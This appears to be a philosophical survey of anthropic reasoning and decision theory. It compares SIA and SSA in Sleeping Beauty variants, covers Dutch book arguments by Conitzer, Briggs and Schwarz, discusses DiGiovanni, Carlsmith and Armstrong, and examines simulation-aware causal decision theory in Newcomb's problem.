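Conitzer thinks the Halfer Rule is untenable. Suppose Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. The researchers have tossed two fair coins, and they show her the result of one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, without telling her which is which. She wakes and sees heads. How confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way? The obvious answer is 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about the other. The Halfer Rule instead gives 1/3, because her evidence rules out only the world with two tails, and the coins match in just one of the three equally likely worlds that remain.

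| Credence that the coins match | On Sunday | After seeing heads | After also learning the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, minimal class (Halfer Rule) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, class of all wakings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Seeing tails would also have lowered her credence to 1/3, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall to 1/3 whatever she sees. Once it has fallen, she knows that learning the day will bring it back to 1/2. She stays awake and loses no memories between seeing the coin and learning the day, so the drug can't explain the second change.

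Using the class of all wakings avoids this result, but Conitzer points out that Beauty's credence in a match still falls to 1/3 if the researchers save money by waking her only on days when that day's coin landed heads. Her credence thus depends on whether they would have woken her on a day when she would have seen tails.

Oddly, the Halfer Rule's answer need not lead to bad bets. Suppose that after seeing heads, Beauty may bet at even odds that the coins match. If both landed heads, she faces this choice twice, so an evidential decision theorist doubles the winnings. If they differ, she sees heads only once. With a credence of 1/3 in a match, she expects

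$$\tfrac13\times 2\times \$1-\tfrac23\times \$1=0$$

and regards even odds as fair, which they are.

But this assumes that her choice after seeing heads is evidence only about her choices after seeing heads. If the researchers offer the same bet after tails, she has every reason to think she would treat it the same way. Accepting then means losing twice when the coins differ as well, so she demands odds of two to one and now turns down bets that are worth taking.

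### Conitzer's Dutch book

Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists uses choices of this kind, which the agent can tell apart but has no reason to make differently. Beauty again wakes on both days and forgets Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can accept a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 if it is not. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers a bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $9 if it is not.

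| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1 on average, so both causal and evidential decision theorists accept it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three sequences of rooms remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. CDT values the new bet at

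$$\tfrac23\times \$9-\tfrac13\times \$24=-\$2$$

and recommends refusing it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one, when there is one:

$$\tfrac23\times \$18-\tfrac13\times \$24=\$4$$

She accepts, and would do the same in a black room, so she loses $2 whatever happens. Being a thirder instead of a halfer would not help her, because both views assign the same credences here.

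The problem is that her sample of black rooms is biased. Waking in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money. Accepting wins in both remaining sequences that contain a black room, so her calculation includes the gains from her policy in black rooms but none of the losses. A causal decision theorist avoids this bias because she ignores black rooms when she is in a white one.

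Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe does not cover this case, because Beauty's winnings in black rooms depend on her present choice. If she treated those winnings as a fixed amount, they would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, and the proof would apply.

The argument therefore relies on a choice in one room being evidence about a choice in the other. An evidential decision theorist could deny this and say that choices are linked only if they are made with exactly the same information. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know that, say, she is deaf in one ear. The case could also include a brain scan showing that the colour of a room has no effect on how Beauty decides. Beauty also doesn't need to be certain that her choices match. With these stakes, the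 bet looks good to her as long as accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by more than a third.

The Dutch book can also work without memory loss. Conitzer describes a version with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes for the white rooms and the other for the black. Each assumes that the other will choose as she does, and together they lose $2. But the Dutch book doesn't extend to cases like Newcomb's problem, in which an act is evidence about something other than a similar choice.

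Oesterheld accepts that his result fails once the agent takes such links into account. This is a serious limitation, because real wakings are never exactly alike. In one well-known variant, Beauty sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a separate coin decides the order. If she sees red, the Halfer Rule leaves three equally likely possibilities, only one of which has heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Neal's fly on the wall has the same effect. An evidential decision theorist who doubts that a fly affects her choices will still count a bet on tails twice, so she will bet as if the probability of heads were 1/5. Although she combines SSA with EDT, she then bets as badly as someone who combines SIA with EDT.

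### How the reference class decides the matter

A different reference class would protect her. Suppose that a bet pays x dollars per waking in world w. Let n be the number of moments in w with exactly Beauty's evidence, r the size of her reference class, and m the number of bets that she expects to decide in the same way, including the present one. If she combines SSA with EDT, she accepts when

$$\sum_w P(w)\times\frac{n_w}{r_w}\times m_w\times x_w>0$$

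SIA with CDT uses P(w) × n × x, which gives the right answer for every additive bet. For an evidential decision theorist, the two sums agree if r equals m, so her reference class should contain exactly those moments whose choices she treats as linked to her own. The table compares the weight she gives two possibilities with the weight she should give them, leaving aside their prior probabilities.

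| Possibilities compared | Reference class | n | r | m | Weight used | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads; tails, with identical wakings | Minimal | 1; 2 | 1; 2 | 1; 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 |
| Tuesday grey; Tuesday opposite, seen from a white room | Minimal | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 2 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 |
| The same | White and black rooms | 1; 1 | 1; 2 | 1; 2 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Deer; no deer, given Adam and Eve's resolution | All people | 2; 2 | 2; 2 billion | 2; 2 | 1 billion : 1 | 1 : 1 |

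If Beauty's reference class includes both white and black rooms, her credence that Tuesday's room is grey becomes ½ when she wakes in a white room. She then values Conitzer's bet at ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3 and refuses it.

Oesterheld has proposed something close to this for other reasons, arguing that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. Conitzer considers a class containing only the white and black rooms and finds it hard to justify. Beauty also wakes in grey rooms, and the only apparent reason to leave them out is that the bookmaker offers no bet there. Leaving them out for that reason would make Beauty's credence about a coin depend on where someone planned to offer her bets. SIA with CDT needs no such adjustment, although it leaves her with the coordination problems that Dai described.

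The last row of the table shows why SSA with EDT can recommend such good bets and still recommend that Adam and Eve resolve to have a child unless a deer appears. When the reference class includes all people, SSA divides the weight of the populous future by the billions of people in it. In Beauty's case, EDT reverses a similar division because she also bets at each of the extra wakings in her reference class. Adam and Eve's descendants do not make the couple's resolution, so EDT does not reverse the division, and the couple expect a deer. The minimal reference class avoids this problem by excluding the descendants.

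The betting results do not support John Leslie's combination of views. He may look like the evidential halfer whom Briggs recommends, since the Doomsday Argument also needs a wide reference class.

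## Whether success in betting should decide what to believe

The betting results support advice such as "if you are an evidential decision theorist, be a double-halfer" only if a belief's success in bets is a reason to hold it. No calculation of winnings can establish that premise. Suppose Beauty is a causal thirder, and after waking she reads a book that converts her to EDT. To keep betting well, she should raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, although the book contained no information about the coin.

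### Updating and following EDT anyway

In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Anthony DiGiovanni calls this premise pragmatism and rejects it. A pragmatist thinks an update rule is reasonable only if the acts a person chooses with it meet standards such as immunity to Dutch books. DiGiovanni thinks a person should first work out what is likely, using epistemic principles that she accepts, and then do what is best given those beliefs. He accepts that this may lead her to combine evidential decision theory (EDT) with SIA, or with SSA and a wide reference class. He also points out that hardly anyone is certain of a decision theory, so a pragmatist would presumably have to adjust her credence about the coin whenever her confidence in EDT changed. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he criticizes more generally the practice of starting from a verdict on which act to choose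 and using it to justify claims about how to make decisions.

DiGiovanni still has to explain the sure loss in Briggs's Dutch book, where a bet on Sunday and another at each waking leave an evidential thirder $5 poorer however the coin lands. His answer depends on whether she can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she decides before updating on waking, sees that the bets together lose money, and commits to refusing the later ones. If she can't, she updates when she wakes and accepts them. He sees no mistake in accepting them, because the bets form a losing package only from Sunday's point of view, and she is no longer choosing from that point of view.

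One could object that on Sunday Beauty would pay nearly $5 to stop herself acting on Monday's belief, so she must not trust it. DiGiovanni replies that under EDT she should choose the best *available* act, and that a commitment makes some acts unavailable. She uses the belief whenever she has a decision to make. Someone might still hold, as a basic principle, that every choice should fit the plan that looked best beforehand. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute this, but he sees no reason to give weight to a world in which the coin landed the other way, since that world doesn't exist. This is less persuasive for Beauty than for an agent who has seen the coin, because Beauty doesn't know which world is real.

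DiGiovanni also argues that the betting test does not consistently favour halfing, even for evidential decision theorists. Suppose ten people stand in a room with their eyes closed. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in red may then take a bet, say one that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. One person, who cares only about her own winnings, opens her eyes and sees that she is wearing red.

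| | Credence in heads | Value of the bet to her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | −$0.25 |
| In red, SIA | 1/11 | −$0.45 |
| In red, SSA with the minimal class | 1/2 | +$2.00 |

With the minimal reference class, her credence stays at 1/2 because someone was going to be wearing red either way, so she accepts a bet that she would have wanted to rule out before the toss. EDT can't correct the error, since she doesn't care about the other people's losses. A selfish evidential decision theorist therefore bets well here with SIA and badly with the kind of halfing that works for Sleeping Beauty. If success in betting decided what to believe, she would have to change her credence about the coin when she came to care more about other people.

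One commenter compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but anyone who follows both adds the red twice. DiGiovanni answers that SIA and EDT have different tasks, since SIA is about what is true and EDT is about what to do. He also denies that his goal is to match the ex ante odds, which is what getting purple stands for in the analogy.

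Wei Dai also argues that an agent who expects her later self to update and then act against her present aims has a reason to change herself so that she stops updating. If most agents eventually do this, almost nobody will update anthropically, which would be strange if anthropic updating were the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni replies that those agents had predecessors who bound them not to update, but he has no such predecessor. Wei Dai then asks why someone who would have bound himself at fifteen, if he had known how, shouldn't now act as if he had. DiGiovanni thinks failing to do so is a mistake only from that earlier self's point of view.

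Another objection concerns DiGiovanni's positive case for updating, which resembles Carlsmith's stories about God filling the world with people. DiGiovanni assumes that a person's perspective is equally likely to be that of any observer in the world. The commenter who made the paint comparison says DiGiovanni gives no argument for this assumption, and DiGiovanni does little more than call it plausible. Double-halfers can reject it. But this is an objection to his epistemology, and it doesn't depend on betting.

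### What else goes into a bet

Carlsmith mostly leaves bets out of his defence of SIA because, as he explains in *An aside on betting in anthropics*, how a person should bet depends not only on her credences but also on her decision theory and on how much she cares about copies of herself. It matters whether she adds up their welfare or averages it, and whether she tries to act as she would have committed to acting at some earlier time.

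Carlsmith's example is an evidential halfer who bets at every waking. She asks to win $20 on heads if she is to risk losing $10 on tails, since on tails her other self would lose $10 too. Carlsmith thinks she can still walk out of the room expecting to see heads with the same confidence as after any other toss. One reply is that expecting something is itself a small bet, since she would also like her other self's expectations to be right. He considers this reply and leaves it open. He compares changing one's beliefs to suit one's bets with convincing oneself that a box is opaque in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Someone who thinks she should take one box even when she can see the money in both can do so without convincing herself of this.

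He also shows that choosing SSA doesn't always prevent double counting. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days whatever happens, and ring a bell shortly after she wakes if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. She hears no bell. SSA with all the wakings in the class now gives heads 1/3, as SIA does, and an evidential decision theorist with that credence will bet as if it were 1/5. (The minimal class avoids this by treating the silence as no evidence about the coin.)

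A commenter asks why an evidential decision theorist should care about a credence that it would be silly for her to bet on, and suspects that SIA seems plausible only to people who already reason evidentially. Carlsmith replies that the main arguments for SIA have nothing to do with EDT. One is that your credence that a coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads should be 1/2. He adds that when he wonders whether there is a multiverse, he wants to know what kind of world he lives in, and he often can't decide how to bet until he has some idea.

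### Armstrong's equivalence

Armstrong draws a more radical lesson from the same facts in *Anthropics*, a 2012 technical report. He argues that an anthropic probability is not enough to determine a decision, and that an agent can change both the probability and her other commitments yet still make the same decision. One of those commitments concerns responsibility. If a policy passes only when ten people all vote for it, each voter can credit herself with the whole policy (total responsibility) or with a tenth of it (divided responsibility).

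Suppose a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two identical people if it lands tails. Each of them can buy a coupon for x pounds that pays £1 on tails, and all their money goes to a cause they share. They know that they will choose alike. If they buy, the cause loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. SIA with divided responsibility values buying at

$$\tfrac13(-x)+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12\times 2(1-x)=\tfrac23-x$$

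and SSA with total responsibility values it at

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\times 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

The second value is always one and a half times the first, so both reasoners buy at any price below about 67p.

| | Value of buying at 60p | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, divided responsibility | +7p | 67p |
| SSA, total responsibility | +10p | 67p |
| SIA, total responsibility | +33p | 80p |
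| SSA, divided responsibility | −10p | 50p |

This is because dividing responsibility among the people in the agent's situation cancels the extra weight that SIA gives to worlds with more of them. For this coupon, divided responsibility leads to the same choice as CDT, and total responsibility to the same choice as EDT. Armstrong therefore also matches SIA combined with CDT to SSA combined with EDT.

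The cancellation requires that the people who share her evidence are the same people who share her decision. Suppose three people make a decision together and only two of them have her evidence. SIA then multiplies by 2, while divided responsibility divides by 3. SSA with total responsibility still gives the same result if its reference class contains all three, because 2/3 of them have her evidence. A commenter on *Anthropics* asked whether the equivalence needs a reference class of exactly the people responsible for the decision, and Armstrong agreed that the class has to be suitable.

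An onlooker who watches someone buy coupons therefore has one equation with two unknowns. Let o be the odds she gives to tails (1 to 1 for a halfer, 2 to 1 for a thirder), and let k be the number of coupons she credits to her own choice if the coin landed tails. Her highest price is

$$x=\frac{ok}{1+ok}$$

If the most she will pay for the coupon is 67p, an onlooker can infer only that o times k is 2. The onlooker could learn k separately, for example by watching her play a prisoner's dilemma against her clone and seeing how she treats the clone's choice. If she cares as much about the clone's winnings as about her copies', the onlooker can then work out her odds from the coupon's price. Without this kind of knowledge about her decision theory and values, nobody can infer her anthropic view from her bets.

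### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong concludes that we can do without anthropic probabilities. His anthropic decision theory adds three principles to what halfers and thirders agree on: the coin is fair, the copies are identical, and each agent has certain preferences.

The first is that an agent can commit her later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. On Sunday, a Beauty devoted to a single cause calculates that a policy of buying coupons is worth 1 − 3x/2 to the cause. She commits to buying below 67p, and this decision doesn't depend on what she will believe when she wakes.

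People whom a machine has just created have no earlier self, like Sleeping Beauty's on Sunday, who could have committed them to a choice. For them, Armstrong uses a second principle: how a decision problem arose makes no difference if the agents, options, consequences and probabilities are the same. So they should choose as if an earlier self had committed them.

The third principle is that two situations call for the same choice if they offer the same possible combinations of choices with the same payoffs to each agent. He needs it only for selfish agents, whose copies want different things. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that the principle tacitly assumes EDT.

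The highest price then depends on what the agent cares about.

| What she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of all the copies | 67p |
| The average welfare of the copies | 50p |
| The average welfare of the copies and eight other people | 64p |
| Herself, identified by her body | 67p |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | 50p |

The two selfish agents differ because of the heads world, where only one of two possible people exists. An agent who identifies with her body doesn't mind a loss there if the other person bears it, but one who identifies with her psychology does, because she counts whoever exists as herself. The averaging agent behaves like an SSA reasoner, and the group she averages over works like a reference class. As the group grows, the most she will pay approaches 67p, just as SSA's answer approaches the thirder's as the reference class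 widens.

For agents who are not identical, Armstrong looks for what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' choices are related that come true if every agent holds them. If two similar players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is true. If both believe they will choose differently, they still reason alike and both defect, so the belief is false. A follower of the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities.

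Armstrong thinks this makes the famous paradoxes harmless. A selfish presumptuous philosopher bets at even odds on the larger universe. One who cares about everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers like him win the same bet. The Doomsday Argument becomes an odd consequence of caring about average welfare. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving to reach 200 trillion people instead of 200 billion. To an agent who cares about average welfare, a promise of £1 if some unrelated event of probability 1/2 occurs is worth about 500 times as much as a promise of £1 if humanity survives, because £1 makes less difference to the average of a larger population. She still thinks extinction is only as likely as the ordinary evidence suggests.

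Armstrong regards the failure of Dutch books to decide between SIA and SSA as one of the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool here. The equivalence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that bets test an anthropic principle and a decision theory only in combination, but one of the principles could still be correct. Carlsmith raises a more practical worry, that an agent who asks what she would have committed herself to still needs some set of credences to answer the question, and that choosing the earlier point of view might raise further anthropic questions.

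### Schwarz's argument from accuracy

Others have tried to settle Beauty's credence without using bets. Schwarz asks which plan for updating her beliefs Beauty should adopt on Sunday night to make her later beliefs as accurate as possible.

For someone who will keep her memories, the best plan is to condition on what she learns and adjust for the passage of time. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will next wake on Monday. If she followed this plan, she would wake up certain that it was Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. Schwarz calls this view steadfast halfing.

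The drug makes this a bad plan, because if the coin lands tails, the researchers reset Beauty's mind on Monday night, and she believes on Tuesday morning whatever she believed on Monday morning. Certainty that it is Monday would be badly wrong on Tuesday, so the plan has to take both mornings into account. Schwarz argues that this is true even if the coin lands heads, because the norms of rationality can't depend on the result of a toss that Beauty doesn't know. If they did, someone who was dogmatically certain of heads would count as rational whenever the coin landed heads.

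The last step is to weigh the three possible wakings. Schwarz gives heads and tails half the weight each and splits the tails half between its two mornings. If V measures how accurate her new credences Cr are at each waking, the plan is worth

$$\tfrac12V(Cr,\text{heads, Monday})+\tfrac14V(Cr,\text{tails, Monday})+\tfrac14V(Cr,\text{tails, Tuesday})$$

On any suitable measure, the best credences equal the weights. Beauty should therefore be a Lewisian halfer, with a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes and, by ordinary conditioning, 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday.

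Adding the scores of the two tails mornings instead of averaging them would give 1/3, as in Briggs's accuracy argument. Briggs let decision theory settle whether to add or average, but Schwarz defends averaging on other grounds. He imagines that a machine will teleport Fred in his sleep to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. If scores are added, Fred should wake up 2/3 confident of tails although he has learned nothing unexpected. Similarly, someone unsure whether quantum mechanics constantly splits people into copies should grow more confident that it does just by staying alive. Schwarz finds this wrong, but an SIA reasoner already accepts similar conclusions and may not be persuaded.

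Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. But he denies that a rational person's beliefs must match her present evidence, because her earlier beliefs constrain them too. He also concedes that Dutch books work against causal halfers. An ideal agent would keep her memories, and he isn't surprised that a bookmaker can exploit someone who can't.

He adds that a bookmaker can exploit thirders as well. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. At each waking she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads, saying it costs her $9. If it landed tails, she receives a single payment of $6 if she says it on both days, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder says "deal" if she is more than 3/4 sure that she says it at the other waking, and then loses $1 in total however the coin landed. This is consistent with Briggs's proof,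 which doesn't cover payoffs that depend on a choice at another waking. Never saying "deal" is also a stable policy for a causal thirder, so she has the same trouble coordinating with herself as the absent-minded driver.

Decision theory may still play some part in this approach. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz considers what Beauty should believe about the coin once the experiment is over. He suggests that the answer may depend on whether she assesses her updating plans by EDT or CDT. EDT gives 1/2. He thinks CDT plausibly does too, but is not sure how to show it.

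### Ackermans's argument from dreams

Ackermans tries to refute Lewisian halfing using only principles that Lewis accepted. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming, early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, before the researchers would wake her. She has both dreams however the coin lands, and in them she can reason as well as when she is awake.

1. While she dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2. Lewis held that she learns nothing relevant to the coin between Sunday and being awake on Monday, so she can't have learned anything relevant by the time of the dream.
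2. She doesn't know which day it is, so she gives some positive credence h to its being Tuesday with the coin having landed heads. That leaves ½ − h for heads and Monday.
3. The researchers wake her. They wouldn't do so on Tuesday after heads, so she rules that possibility out and conditions:

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\tfrac12-h}{1-h}<\tfrac12$$

If h is 0.1, for example, her credence in heads falls to about 0.44. Ackermans then assumes that the dreaming Beauty finds Monday and Tuesday equally likely and treats the day as independent of the coin. These assumptions make h equal to 1/4, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/3. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, also argues that thirding satisfies standard Bayesian principles.

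A Lewisian might object that Beauty can't condition on being woken, because she could never have learned the opposite. Ackermans replies with a case in which a person has no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and will kill her in five seconds if it lands heads, unless it is 1 June. Five seconds later she is still alive. Conditioning lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/31, which seems right, even though she could not have lived to learn the opposite. To protect Lewis's answer, she would have to move all the credence of the excluded possibilities to "heads and 1 June" and keep her credence in heads at 1/2.

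Another response is that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but remembering a dream that she would have had however the coin landed is no evidence about the coin, so it is hard to see why the dream should change her credence. A Lewisian who says that it should has to hold, like Schwarz, that credence should depend on more than evidence. Even then, Ackermans asks why a Beauty who did not dream couldn't work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed, and adopt that credence.

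Ackermans also attacks Schwarz's argument directly. In Schwarz's version of the story, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. The dream argument fails there, since a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday. In Lewis's version, they erase that memory however the coin lands. After heads, Sunday is then the last day Beauty remembers on Wednesday as well as on Monday, so her Sunday plan applies on both days and Schwarz's formula averages over them. This halves the weight of the heads waking on Monday, and the formula gives heads a credence of 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug also erases Tuesday, it gives 3/7. It seems absurd that Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday.

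Averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart solves this problem and gives 1/2 in all three versions. Ackermans considers this the best defence of Lewisian halfing, but thinks it is unstable. If the goal is accuracy, Beauty should also care how accurate she will be later on Monday, after she learns the day. If she gives that later moment equal weight and uses a standard measure of accuracy, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42.

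None of this refutes double-halfers, as Ackermans acknowledges. They already reject ordinary conditioning when Beauty learns only where she is in time, so they can reject it in the third step of the dream argument. The June example need not be a problem for them either, because the date of the coin toss is a fact about the world, so the person's survival rules out whole worlds and not just positions within one. Evidential decision theorists can therefore still hold the double-halfer view, which the betting results support for them, though it still has the problems that Conitzer found.

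If either Schwarz or Ackermans is right about Beauty's credence, she can settle it before anyone offers her a bet. If it is 1/3, Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders is at most a reason to give up EDT or to make commitments on Sunday, not a reason to become a halfer. If it is 1/2, Hitchcock's Dutch book is at most a reason to give up CDT, and a Lewisian halfer who does so is still open to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. A thirder who takes such losses seriously may still end up with SIA and CDT, as Briggs advises, but she gets there by changing her decision theory. How much weight she should give the losses depends on whether a good decision theory can ever leave its followers poorer than a rival theory would, and two-boxers have always held that it can.

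## When a causal decision theorist might be the simulation

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which causal decision theorists end up poorer. But some of them may be able to take one box without giving up their theory, if they believe they might be the predictor's simulation.

Suppose the predictor makes the forecast by running a detailed computer simulation of the player and watching which boxes it takes. A good enough simulation has the player's memories and believes it is looking at real boxes, so someone facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and taking one box will cause the million to go in. If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000, as usual. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real person to get as much money as possible.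 CDT then favours one-boxing by

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s-1{,}000\,(1-s)$$

When s is 1/2, she expects to gain $500,000 and lose $500 by one-boxing, so it is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value as long as s is above 1/1,001.

This doesn't require the choice to affect the past. In a comment on the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, Neal compares the player to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or great-grandchild. She can still choose acts for their effects without knowing which she is.

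### Neal and Aaronson

Neal wrote a paper on this idea in the 1980s, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and returned to it in 2006. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came up with it independently in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). He wanted to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past.

Both argue that an accurate predictor would have to simulate the player. In Aaronson's example, the player thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts the letters, gets an odd number and takes one box. Anyone who can reliably predict such choices must be able to predict her memories and passing thoughts. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that is enough to predict your future behaviour, so on his definition the predictor is running another copy of the player.

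Neal doesn't use this definition, but thinks that accurate prediction would require measuring the player's brain and simulating it. If functionalism is true, and a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is conscious. The two-boxers' argument about the friend who can see into the opaque box then no longer supports taking both boxes. If the player is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who does exist and understands the situation will recommend taking one box.

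### What the argument takes for granted

The simulation must have the same evidence as the person. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), imagines that signs on the wall tell each of them which one they are. The simulation takes one box, so the predictor adds the million, and the real person takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Such signs would give the predictor a poor record, so a predictor with a good record can't allow them.

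The player could also be in the simulation only if it contains a conscious copy of her. *Outside the Box*, from the physics research funder FQXi, describes Patrick Hayden's suggestion that a quantum computer could learn the result of a simulation without creating such a copy. A player who knew that the predictor used this method would know that she was real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

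The simulation must care about the real person's money. Neal suggests that it might sympathize with the person, or that the player might have planned to give the money to charity. Aaronson assumes that both want the real person to be rich. Carlsmith objects that the player may care only about herself. If the predictor deletes the simulation as soon as it chooses, the simulation gains nothing either way, while the real person gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. A selfish causal decision theorist who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person therefore expects to be $500 better off taking both boxes.

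Carlsmith's main argument against CDT concerns a selfish agent of this kind. Two perfect copies in separate rooms can each either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. Under CDT, both should keep the thousand, for the same reason as in Schwarz's game between clones. It doesn't matter that neither knows which copy she is, because keeping the thousand is better for either one. Carlsmith finds this advice crazy, since the copies are bound to choose alike and could each have had a million.

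Finally, the argument requires the predictor to use a simulation. A predictor could instead look at the player's genes, or at how similar people have chosen. Neal replies that anyone who wants us to take Newcomb's problem seriously should at least suggest how such accurate predictions are possible without simulation or backward causation. That is fair if the predictor is nearly infallible, but a predictor could be right 75 per cent of the time without simulating anyone, and with the usual prizes EDT still recommends taking one box at that accuracy.

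A commenter on Aaronson's post noticed that the argument could also undermine itself. If Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether the player had heard of it and agreed with it. The predictor would then not need a simulation, and the player would do better to take both boxes.

### Payoffs that separate SIA from SSA

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, SIA and SSA both give the player a 1/2 chance of being the simulation. Their answers differ when the simulation might not exist. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor simulates the player and fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes one box. On heads, there is no simulation, and a second toss decides whether to fill the box. This predictor is right 75 per cent of the time.

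This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser on heads and two on tails. In the SSA column, the reference class is everyone who faces the boxes.

| Who the player might be | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Real person, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Real person, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Simulation, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With the usual prizes, a causal decision theorist takes one box under either rule. She expects to gain about $332,667 from doing so under SIA and $249,250 under SSA. But suppose the opaque box holds M dollars instead of a million when it is full. The advantage of one-boxing is then

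$$\text{SIA: }\ \tfrac13M-\tfrac23\times 1{,}000\qquad\qquad \text{SSA: }\ \tfrac14M-\tfrac34\times 1{,}000$$

The SIA reasoner takes one box if M is more than 2,000, and the SSA reasoner only if M is more than 3,000. When M is 2,500, taking one box is better by $167 under SIA, while taking both is better by $125 under SSA.

Before the game, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and that of two-boxing is 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so the SIA reasoner does better. The table also includes evidential decision theorists, who treat their own choice as evidence of what both the person and the simulation do. The last two columns give the advantage each player sees in one-boxing.

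| | Takes one box if M is more than | M = $2,500 | M = $1,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | $2,000 | +$250 | −$125 |
| SIA with CDT | $2,000 | +$167 | −$83 |
| SSA with EDT | $2,000 | +$250 | −$125 |
| SIA with EDT | $1,500 | +$667 | +$167 |
| SSA with CDT | $3,000 | −$125 | −$313 |

This is the same pattern as in the betting cases. The simulation's choice determines whether the real person gets M, and the real person's choice determines whether she gets the extra $1,000. Her total is the sum of the two amounts, so the problem is additive, and by Conitzer's theorem SIA with CDT does as well as possible.

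The two rules can lead to different choices even at the original stakes if there are more simulations. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs 2,000 of them and picks one at random to decide whether to fill the box. Beforehand, one-boxing is still worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. An SIA reasoner who follows CDT is almost sure that she is a simulation, and if she is, she has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the one picked. She expects to gain about $498 by one-boxing. An SSA reasoner who follows CDT puts the probability that she is a simulation at just under 1/2. She expects to lose about $250 by one-boxing, so she takes both boxes and gives up an average of $499,000.

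### How far the method extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can always reach the best policy by changing her beliefs about who she might be. They judge policies evidentially, counting everything a policy indicates about predictors and twins. (If a predictor relied on the player's DNA, a causal decision theorist would see no benefit, at any point in her life, in committing to take only one box.) They want the best policy to be stable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate.

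Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice and forgets the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that on each occasion Theodora cooperates with probability

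$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven possible choosers, six of whom are simulations in Theodora's head and one of whom is real. Under SIA, her credence that she is the real one is 1/7. If she is real, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is a simulation, her cooperating may lead Theodora to cooperate, which is worth 3.

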